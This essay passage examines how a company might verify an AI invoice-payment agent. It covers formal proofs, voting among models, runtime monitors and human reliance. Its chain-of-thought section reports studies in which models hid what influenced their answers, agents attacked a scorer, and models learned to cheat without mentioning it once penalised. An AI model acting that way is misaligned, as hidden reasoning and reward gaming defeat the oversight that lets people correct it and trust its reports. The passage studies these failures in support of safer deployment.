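One objection to this approach is that it is hard to scale. Cyc's staff have been adding knowledge for four decades, yet few researchers outside the company have adopted its methods. Many reasoners related to s(CASP) have a different problem with scale, because they first replace every general rule with all its particular cases. A rule about matching 10,000 invoices with 10,000 orders would become 100 million statements. s(CASP) avoids this by processing only what the question requires, though someone still has to supply the rules.

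Systems of this kind are also brittle. If nobody has written a rule for partial deliveries, the reasoner may give no answer for an invoice that covers half an order, or may apply a general rule that doesn't fit. Tudor and colleagues describe programs that learn rules and exceptions from data, such as the exception for penguins, so that people don't have to write them by hand. But if the data include no partial deliveries, the program won't learn a rule for them.

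False premises are harder to deal with, because valid reasoning preserves them. Suppose a conclusion depends on *n* premises, and each is true with probability *r*, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are true is

r^n.

If an argument has 50 premises, each 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 95%. The company needs a rate of 99.7% before it stops checking payments, so each premise in a ten-premise argument would have to be about 99.97% reliable. These figures may understate how often the answer is right, because an answer can be right by luck even when a premise is false, but the reasoning is still no more reliable than its premises.

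Many of those premises may come from a language model. Tudor and colleagues describe chatbots in which a language model translates ordinary sentences into logical statements, s(CASP) reasons about them, and the language model translates the result back. If the model translates "we accept everything except the delivery charge" as acceptance of the whole invoice, the agent can make a wrong payment even though its reasoning is valid. A clerk who reads the explanation would at least find the false premise listed there, which an opaque answer would not show.

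Much of the evidence for s(CASP) consists of small example programs and earlier applications, including a program that advises doctors on treating chronic heart failure. These show that s(CASP) can do the required kinds of reasoning, but not how often it would handle a real invoice correctly, so the company would need the same clean tests as for any other agent.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A valid explanation of why the agent paid an invoice doesn't rule out harmful effects, such as a second payment for the same goods. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving that such effects won't happen. In this approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model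 is right. Others can then check the proof.

The invoice company could use this approach to prevent double payments:

1. In the world model, each purchase order is either open or paid. A payment instruction sends the money and changes the order from open to paid, and a paid order never becomes open again.
2. The specification requires that the company never pay for the same order twice.
3. The software around the agent refuses to send a payment unless the order is open. The verifier proves that this is enough, because the first payment changes the order to paid, it stays paid, and the software therefore refuses a second payment.

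The proof covers every possible sequence of invoices, including ones that no tester would think of. It also holds however badly the agent chooses what to pay, because the software refuses the second payment.

Suppose the bank sends the money but the connection fails before its confirmation arrives. The software still lists the order as open, so it sends the instruction again and the bank pays the supplier twice. The proof contains no error, but it relies on a world model in which the money and the record always change together.

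In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody can prove the symbols describe the physical world. He doubts that anyone will soon have models accurate enough to support strong guarantees against the threats people worry about most.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model needs only the detail that the specification requires, and can include uncertainty about the rest. The invoice company could change its model so that any confirmation may go missing. The verifier would then fail to find a proof, and might identify the sequence of events that causes the double payment. The company could then give each payment a unique reference and have the bank reject any repeat.

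The new proof assumes that the bank rejects repeats, which the company can test. Suppose the confirmation goes missing for one payment in 1,000, the software resends each of those payments once, and the bank wrongly accepts at most one repeat in 10,000. The chance of a double payment is then at most one in 10 million. Showing that directly would take about 30 million payments without a duplicate. Showing the bank's error rate takes about 30,000 deliberate repeats, all rejected, and the company can count missing confirmations in its own records.

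So the reply works well where people can list what might go wrong and test each assumption separately. It works much less well for a specification such as "the agent harms nobody", because nobody has a precise definition of harm or a reliable model of how people will react to the agent's actions. Even in the payment example, the model doesn't cover who owns the bank account on file, so the proof doesn't protect against a fraudster who has already had the account details changed.

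### What a model's written reasoning is worth

Most users of language models have neither proofs nor explicit rules, but they can often read the model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. A person or another program can check this text for mistakes and signs of bad intentions. Unlike a Lean proof, it may leave out what led to the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it includes this.

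Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". This made the models more likely to choose "(A)" even when it was wrong, and they justified it with plausible arguments that didn't mention the pattern. Such biases reduced accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 kinds of task.

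Models trained to reason at length mention such influences more often, but still not often enough. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

A silent chain of thought is therefore weak evidence. Suppose half of a model's answers depend on a hint, the model mentions the hint in a quarter of those cases, and it never claims to have used one when it hasn't. If its reasoning mentions no hint, the probability that it used one is

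(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 0.43.

Reading the reasoning and finding nothing wrong has lowered the probability only from 50% to 43%.

If a model's reasoning admits to misconduct, that is much stronger evidence of misconduct than silence is of good behaviour. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about getting access to the scorer, which investigators could hardly have learned from the agents' actions alone. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that a second model caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the first model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when they penalised the first model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Training a model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning may therefore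 remove the evidence of misconduct that the reasoning would otherwise contain.

The difficulty of the task may matter too. A model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything, so its explanation may play no part in reaching the answer. If a task is too long for the model to do without notes, the notes have to contain some of the real work. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models had trouble hiding what they were doing on such tasks without considerable help. This is encouraging for long tasks, but as models become able to do more without notes, they can also hide more.

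In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced *monitorability* in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that the model's reasoning had become less useful for detecting misbehaviour. A company that monitors its agent by reading its reasoning would therefore need to retest this method whenever the supplier changes the model, for instance by planting a false purchase order and checking whether the discrepancy appears in the reasoning. The company can stop a payment if the agent admits wrongdoing in its reasoning, but it shouldn't drop the clerk's checks because the reasoning looks innocent.

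### Research without a mechanical checker

Scientific research contains some steps that a machine can check and many that it can't. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that generate ideas, run experiments and write up the results, mostly in AI research. It ranks formal proofs as the strongest checks available, followed by tests that run a program or measure something physical. Human judgment ranks lower, and another model's opinion is near the bottom.

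Systems with a strong check on their output have produced some of the clearest successes. In FunSearch, a language model proposes programs and a separate evaluator runs and scores them, which has led to advances in mathematics. A language model is a less dependable judge than an evaluator of this kind. In tests of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it acted as its own evaluator. Physical experiments can also be an unreliable check, because someone has to interpret the results. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reportedly made dozens of inorganic compounds, but other researchers later questioned how it had identified them.

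Ding and colleagues examined what was public about 24 working systems. Twenty had public code, but only nine had public random seeds or execution records, which are needed to reproduce a run, and only nine had a reported method of checking that their findings were new. Nine systems ran the whole research cycle by themselves. Of these, seven had their results checked only by mechanically re-running something, one had a claimed validation that nobody outside had confirmed, and the only one with external validation predates language-model agents. These figures are rough because the sample is small and a second person who classified the systems agreed with the first less often about novelty checks and autonomy than about released code. They still suggest that outsiders can usually get a system's code but often can't establish whether the claims made for it are true.

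Human experts can judge such claims, and their verdict may differ sharply from the impression the finished work gives. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers may judge an answer too harshly when it differs from their own. But a test of whether the agents' code ran would have missed what the researchers objected to.

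Expert review of this kind is slow, and it can't catch everything even when the code and data are public. Suppose an agent tries 20 analyses of data that contain no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of producing an apparently significant result. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the agent reports only that result, a reviewer can re-run its code and get the same number. To discover the problem, she needs a record of the other 19 analyses or new data on which to repeat the reported one.

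## Redundant systems and simple safety backups

A company that can't check an agent's answer can have other agents attempt the same task and compare the results. Engineers have long used this method, running several systems at once and following the majority. They also build simple backups that take over when a complex system is about to do something dangerous. Either design can make the whole more reliable than its parts, provided the parts don't all fail together.

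### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three agents each handle 90% of invoices correctly, and the company follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two of them are right is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.

Voting has cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Now suppose that half of each agent's errors have a shared cause, such as blurred scans that all three misread. The blurred scans make up 5% of invoices, and all three agents get them wrong. On the remaining 95%, each agent fails with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, which brings its total error rate back to 10%. The majority is wrong on about 0.8% of those, so the overall error rate is

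0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 0.058,

and the majority is right only about 94% of the time. Adding agents hardly helps. Five independent agents would be right 99.1% of the time, but with the blurred scans no number of agents can get above 95%. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*.

Shared causes of failure most undermine claims of very high reliability. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three flight programs that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently, the chance that a majority fails during a one-hour flight is about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be anything from zero to about 1%. It is hard to narrow this range by testing, because the whole system fails whenever two of the three programs fail together. Showing that joint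 failures are rare enough therefore takes about as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable enough, which is far too much for an airliner.

### Programs written separately

Identical copies of a program contain identical bugs, so redundant software needs separately written versions, an approach called *N-version programming*. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether such versions fail independently.

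Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random cases and compared its results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 126 cases would have had joint failures.

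About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics but not in a computer's rounded arithmetic. The programmers had not copied one another, and the programs that failed together came from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

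Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles, disputed the result, as did several of his former students. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote them as blaming a "casual programming process", too little testing and too small a problem. The critics also claimed that their own experiments had found few shared faults.

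The reply is convincing on the main point. The critics had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also found no sign that the critics had tested for independence. A later NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, did test for independence and also rejected it. Another of the critics, Michael Lyu, still called the matter debatable in 2005, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, written with Cai and Vouk.

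Voting did help in the experiment. Knight and Leveson reported an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a majority vote of three, an improvement of about 17 times. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about 0.000001. An engineer could therefore reasonably use three versions, but couldn't calculate their combined reliability by multiplying their individual failure rates.

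Two versions can also be useful without a vote if stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. The invoice company could likewise pay only when two agents agree and send every other invoice to the clerk. It would then make a wrong payment only if both agents made the same mistake on an invoice, because different mistakes would send the invoice to the clerk.

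### Mistakes that language models share

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, which has revived interest in N-version programming, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). A company can also ask models from several developers the same question. How much this improves reliability depends on how often those models make the same mistake.

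Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. If they had picked wrong answers at random, the figures would have been 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

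Some of this agreement may come from flawed questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models gave the same "wrong" answer, and in some cases the error was in the test. Flawed questions account for a larger share of a very accurate model's errors, which could partly explain why the best models seem to make the same mistakes.

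The pattern also appears in specialist work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which the paper cites as evidence that the group "knows" the answer. That inference is weak because, if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. The comparison with the best model is more useful, though a company would need its own test results to know which model was best.

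Suppose the invoice company uses two agents that are each right 99% of the time. Suppose also that half of each agent's errors fall on invoices that both get wrong, and that they make the same mistake on 60% of those invoices. If the company pays only when the agents agree, it will pay about 0.3% of invoices wrongly, just under its limit of 0.31%. The clerk would have to handle only the invoices on which the agents disagree, a little over 1% of the total. Because the margin is so thin, the company would need to test the pair together on at least 958 invoices instead of relying on separate tests of each agent.

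A second model that grades the first one's work can miss errors that both models make. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better when a model's errors are random slips. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 (1,048,575) moves. Leading models at the time rarely solved the puzzle with more than five or six discs when they had to write out the whole solution.

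The researchers' system, MAKER, made a fresh request to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move:

1. The model received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs. It returned the next move and the position that would result.
2. MAKER discarded any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, since the model was usually confused when it produced one.
3. MAKER kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the resulting position to the next request.

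If the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and only one wrong answer competes with it, a vote that requires a lead of *k* picks the right answer with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

Suppose *p* is 99.9%. Without voting, the chance of getting a million moves in a row right is practically zero. With a required lead of two votes, it is about 35%, and with a lead of three, it is 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so very long tasks don't need many more votes per step.

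MAKER completed the puzzle without a mistake. One run can't establish how often it would succeed, but if the moves are independent and equally likely to fail, a million correct moves suggest a failure rate, after voting, below about three in a million per move.

Several conditions made this possible. The right move depends only on the current position and the previous move, so each request can omit the rest of the history. Every move has exactly one right answer, so a program can count votes by exact match. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. The model could safely answer the same question many times because MAKER acted only on the winning answer. Its errors also rarely fell on the same move twice. In two runs on a sample of 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. However, one move in the full run needed 18 votes, for no apparent reason.

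An ordinary computer program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, so the result matters only if the method works on other tasks. In a small follow-up, they had the agents decide how to break up multiplication problems. Voting raised the success rate to 100% for five-digit numbers and about 95% for six-digit ones.

Step-by-step voting succeeded on a task of a million steps, but it can fail on a much shorter one if the model is usually wrong on even a single step. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested it on a harder puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. With 12 pieces on each side, the solution takes only 168 moves. Most of these were easy, but OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few of them, and voting then favours the wrong answer. If *p* is 40%, requiring a lead of three votes picks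 the right move only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten picks it less than 2% of the time.

To address this, Pushkin and Abbé ask the model for the next eight moves whenever its votes on a single move disagree. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct itself. With this change, o4-mini could solve the puzzle with up to 13 pieces a side, compared with 11 when it took each step in isolation. A mistake that the model makes in every vote still gets through, because unanimous votes don't trigger the request for eight moves. The hard steps differed between models, so a mixed group of models might do better here than on the multiple-choice questions, but Pushkin and Abbé only suggest this.

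The invoice company could have several agents vote on the total of a scanned invoice, since the total has one right answer. Voting would do little to detect a forged email announcing a supplier's new bank account, because every agent would read the same forgery, and a competent fraudster would design it to convince them all.

### A complex system with a simple backup

The second design doesn't need several systems that are equally good at the job. In *runtime assurance*, a simple monitor watches a complex system and hands control to a simple backup when a safety limit is near. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential version called the Simplex architecture. It has four parts, which a driverless warehouse truck can illustrate:

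- The **complex controller** does the job well but is too complicated to verify. Here it is a neural network that steers the truck.
- The **monitor** measures the truck's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle.
- The **switching rule** determines when the backup takes over.
- The **backup** applies the brakes.

The backup must take over while it can still succeed. If the truck moves at speed *v*, brakes at a rate *a* and takes a time *t* to react, and its distance sensor can be wrong by *e*, the rule has to switch when the distance to a stationary obstacle falls to

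v² / (2a) + v × t + e.

A truck moving at 10 metres per second needs 13 metres to stop, assuming braking of 5 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.2 seconds and a sensor error of 1 metre. This distance doesn't depend on the neural network, so a backup rule that brakes 13 metres from an obstacle will stop the truck in time however badly the network steers, provided the measurements are right and the brakes work as assumed. If a wet floor halves the braking, the truck needs 23 metres, and the same rule will brake too late to prevent a crash.

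Simplicity also helps with the problem of common causes. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, analyse a related arrangement in which a complex channel and a simple one run side by side, and the system fails only if both miss the same deadline. They don't ask how often the simple channel fails. They ask how likely it is to be imperfect at all, which is a sensible question about a program small enough to analyse completely. If the complex channel fails at a rate *f* and the simple one has a probability *b* of being imperfect, the rate at which the whole system fails is at most

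f × b.

Engineers can multiply the complex channel's failure rate by the chance that the simple channel is imperfect, even though they couldn't multiply two failure rates. Whether the simple channel is perfect is fixed, so a failure of the complex channel on a particular occasion doesn't change the odds. If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 hours and the simple one has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 hours on average. But there is still a 1% chance that the backup has a fault and may give no protection when it is needed. The engineers could also misjudge both numbers for the same reason. Burns and Littlewood argue that this is unlikely for deadlines, because engineers measure the speed of one channel and calculate that of the other. Both channels would still fail together if someone had set the deadline too late.

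### Avoiding the ground

The best-known success of runtime assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014. The complex controller here is a human pilot, who may pass out in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up. Earlier systems only sounded a warning, which an unconscious pilot can't act on.

The monitor continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the backup rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up hard, then returns control to the pilot. Its designers ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Pilots would soon switch off a system that interrupted normal low flying.

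Lockheed Martin, which developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with the Air Force and NASA, reported that it had saved eight pilots in seven incidents by mid-2019. Later counts are higher. In one case in 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona and the system pulled his aircraft out of a steep dive. These incidents are strong evidence that the backup can work in real emergencies, but they aren't enough to calculate its failure rate, which would also require counting the times it should have acted and didn't.

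Avoiding collisions with the ground suits this design unusually well. The ground stays where the map shows it, the limit is a distance from the ground that a computer can calculate, and climbing is almost always safe. The designers also don't have to define good flying, because the pilot may fly in any way above that limit.

### Where the claim of reliability moves

With a backup in place, an accident happens only if the complex system heads into danger and the monitor or backup fails. If the complex system heads into danger *h* times an hour and the monitor or backup fails in a fraction *m* of those cases, accidents happen h × m times an hour. An engineer with no evidence that the complex system is safe has to assume that *h* is large and base the whole safety claim on *m*. A low *m* is usually easier to establish than a low *h*, because testers can stage dangers instead of waiting for them.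 By the usual calculation, 2,995 staged dangers without a failure would show that *m* is below one in 1,000.

The staged dangers have to resemble the real ones. A complex system that learns from rewards may spend much of its time just inside the limit, where small measurement errors matter most. It may also find situations that the monitor doesn't recognise, just as the agents in the Hugging Face incident looked for ways around a scorer. In either case, *m* would be higher in use than in the tests.

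In many jobs, stopping is not a safe default. A truck can stop safely in a warehouse, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is a danger, and a surgical robot can't let go halfway through an operation. In such jobs, the backup needs enough skill to finish the work or hand it over safely, and a more skilled backup is harder to verify. In office work, doing nothing is often nearly safe. If the invoice company's backup holds a payment for the clerk, the usual result is a delay.

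Few limits can also be defined exactly. A monitor can check precisely whether an order has already been paid or whether a payment exceeds the order amount, but not whether an email is honest or a contract term unfair. The company could use a second language model to judge such cases, but that model would be as hard to verify as the agent and might make the same mistakes.

### Capping the loss

A company can limit the damage from a failure even when no monitor can recognise every failure. This also lowers the reliability the agent needs, because halving the damage from an error doubles the failure rate at which the company can stop checking the agent's work.

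Suppose the company lets the agent pay invoices without review only when they are for $500 or less. The loss from a wrong payment falls from $2,000 to at most $500, so the acceptable failure rate rises from 0.31% to 1.25%. To show that the agent meets this rate, the company needs 239 tests without a failure on invoices of that size, instead of 958. The clerk still has to check every larger invoice.

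Making actions reversible has a similar effect. If the bank holds each payment for a day and the company discovers and cancels half of the wrong ones in that time, the average loss from a $2,000 error falls to $1,000, and the acceptable failure rate doubles to about 0.63%. This works only if somebody can notice the error within the day, which a fraudster will try to prevent.

A daily limit caps the agent's total payments for the day, which a limit on each payment can't do because the agent could pay a $5,000 invoice in ten parts or make the same small mistake thousands of times. If the bank refuses to send more than $20,000 a day without a clerk's approval, the company can't lose more than that in a day through unchecked payments, whether the agent has misread a scan, believed a fraudster or acted against its instructions. The company can make this claim without knowing how likely the agent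 is to fail. It needs to know only that the bank enforces the limit and that the agent can't change it, so the company should set the limit at the bank rather than in the agent's instructions.

Permissions can also rule out some failures entirely. An agent that has no access to suppliers' bank details can't redirect their payments, even if someone sends it a persuasive email requesting the change. But a cap on payments limits only the money that leaves the account. If the agent can send email, it can still disclose a supplier's confidential prices to a competitor, and that disclosure can't be undone.

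## How people's reliance compares with actual reliability

Many of the invoice company's safeguards depend on a clerk, who checks payments, audits samples and handles whatever the agent passes to him. The calculations so far assume that he catches 80% of wrong payments and that the company relies on the agent only as far as the evidence justifies. Research on people who work with automated systems gives reason to doubt both assumptions.

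### Trust that matches the system

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) reports that early studies of computer decision aids found users following advice even when it was clearly wrong, which researchers called *automation bias*. People also make the opposite mistake. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an influential review, gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

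Lee and See describe well-placed trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity. *Calibration* here means how well a person's trust matches what the system can do, not the match between a model's stated confidence and its results. A finance director who thinks an agent gets 99.9% of payments right when it gets 98% right trusts it too much.

*Resolution* is how much her trust changes when the system's capability changes. Suppose the agent's reliability improves from 90% to 99.9%, but her estimate of it rises only from 97% to 98%. She would use the agent with checks throughout, although she should have kept it switched off at first and used it without checks after it improved.

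*Specificity* is how closely trust follows particular functions and moments. A clerk with high functional specificity trusts the agent on routine invoices but not on disputed ones. If he also has high temporal specificity, he trusts it less just after its supplier replaces the model. The *Royal Majesty*'s crew lacked temporal specificity, since they kept trusting the navigation system after it stopped working properly.

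Better-calibrated trust doesn't always change what people do. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study in which information about a system improved users' judgment of its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Researchers studying reliance therefore have to measure behaviour.

### What people accept and what they catch

According to *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), two rates measure appropriate reliance: how often a person accepts correct outputs and how often they catch wrong ones. A single agreement figure can hide a very low catch rate. For example, if an agent handles 970 of 1,000 invoices correctly, a clerk who reviews and approves them all makes the right decision 97% of the time but catches none of the 30 errors.

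| | Clerk approves | Clerk stops | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent right (970) | 960 | 10 | 99% of right payments accepted |
| Agent wrong (30) | 24 | 6 | 20% of wrong payments caught |

The clerk agrees with the agent on 98.4% of the invoices, and his verdict is right on 96.6%, yet four-fifths of the wrong payments go through. A clerk who approved everything without looking would score higher on both measures, with 100% agreement and 97% accuracy.

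At its usual costs, the company loses about $34 per invoice with the clerk in the table, who catches six of the 30 wrong payments. If he caught 24, it would gain about $2 per invoice. The company therefore can't tell whether this agent is worth using until it has measured how many wrong payments the clerk catches.

Williams also separates errors of commission, which a reviewer can see in the output, from errors of omission, which she can't. A lawyer can find invented cases in an AI-drafted document by looking up every citation, but she has to redo the research to discover that the draft leaves out a decisive case. Similarly, a clerk who reviews outgoing payments won't see an invoice that the agent failed to pay.

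Courts rely on human review without knowing how often it catches AI mistakes. In 2026, New York's courts adopted a model rule, which judges may choose to impose, requiring anyone who files an AI-assisted document to carefully review it first. Williams finds that existing studies of legal AI don't measure how likely a reviewer is to catch its mistakes. A public database lists more than 2,293 incidents of AI fabrications in legal cases, but it can't include fabrications that nobody noticed.

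### When people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

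The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both people alone and the AI alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One group of researchers used the same design for three tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. In identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

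Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. This would explain both results, since someone who can hardly recognise fake reviews has little chance of noticing when the AI misjudges one.

Their results don't show that the company should dismiss its clerk as soon as the agent outperforms him. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision and so could replace a right answer with a wrong one. The clerk, however, can only stop a payment, and wrongly stopping one costs the company just the $20 it would have saved. The experiments also mostly scored average performance, which gives little weight to rare, expensive errors.

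In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) examined generative AI separately, using AI agents to find studies and extract their results. By October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because it comes from only 171 comparisons. Results were better where people and AI handled separate parts of a task.

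The researchers themselves relied on AI agents and checked 30 papers by hand at each stage. Even if they had found no mistakes, a sample of 30 would rule out only error rates above about 10%. They also had a different AI model check a sample, but acknowledge that the two models may make similar errors.

### Guessing from one answer to the next

People often have to guess from a few answers where an AI system will succeed. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make these guesses. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, then revised their estimate. The study collected 18,972 examples across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change people's estimates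 for the other, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where a change seemed likely.

People sometimes changed their confidence in a model mistakenly. After seeing Llama-2 70B correctly answer a question about saving and spending, they became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, but it got that problem wrong. The model also correctly tracked football players as they swapped positions in one question but failed on a nearly identical one.

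This way of guessing can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who learns what the first model can do gives it only arithmetic, and it makes no mistakes. She assumes that the second can do all mathematics, so she gives it single-variable calculus problems too, and it gets them all wrong.

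To compare real models, the researchers trained a small language model to predict people's revisions, then scored its predictions against eight models' actual answers. If *b* is a person's estimate that a model will be right, the score for a question is

b if the model is right, and α(1 − b) if it is wrong.

The weight α depends on how confident the person must be before using the model. It is 1 if she needs 50% confidence and 99 if she needs 99%. The researchers then divided each total by the highest possible score. GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) and worst at the 99% threshold (0.379).

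The last-place result is weak evidence that better models mislead people more, because the other seven models all scored between 0.381 and 0.392. The fact that every score was so low matters more. At a 99% threshold, nearly all of the score comes from questions a model gets wrong, so 0.38 means people would have given GPT-4 about a 60% chance of correctly answering questions it failed. These models are old, and people who see hundreds of answers may judge better than people who see one.

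### Confidence from the wrong mission

This kind of guess contributed to deaths in the case of the Patriot, an American air-defence system. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) describes the case, drawing on a 2003 report from Britain's Directorate of Air Staff and the work of the researcher Hawley. The US Army knew that the Patriot's autonomous mode had problems when used against aircraft, but considered it suitable for missile defence under human oversight.

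In the 1991 Gulf War, the Patriot air defense system reportedly succeeded against most of the missiles it engaged, although 28 American soldiers died in a barracks when it failed to engage an incoming missile. In Iraq in 2003, it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18C, killing three people.

Patriot's success against missiles showed that it could hit them, but didn't show that it could tell them from friendly aircraft. Even for missiles, nine successes in nine attempts rule out only failure rates above 28%. Prewar tests included a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. Tens of thousands of friendly flights followed, many with features absent from all the tests. If one flight in 10,000 leads to a mistaken attack, 500 tests have only about a 5% chance of revealing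 the problem, even if they match real flights perfectly.

Patriot's operators had enough time to examine the tracks and stop both attacks. According to Razin and Alexander, the operators didn't because they had been trained to trust the system, even when it reported something unusual. Many other factors contributed, and the absence of any one of them would have prevented the deaths. But the human oversight that was supposed to make the autonomous mode acceptable failed both times.

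### Why experienced users approve more

Users of coding agents also hand over more control with experience. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the time its programming agent Claude Code worked before stopping, among the longest sessions, had risen from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, this rises to more than 40% for users with 750 sessions, but experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

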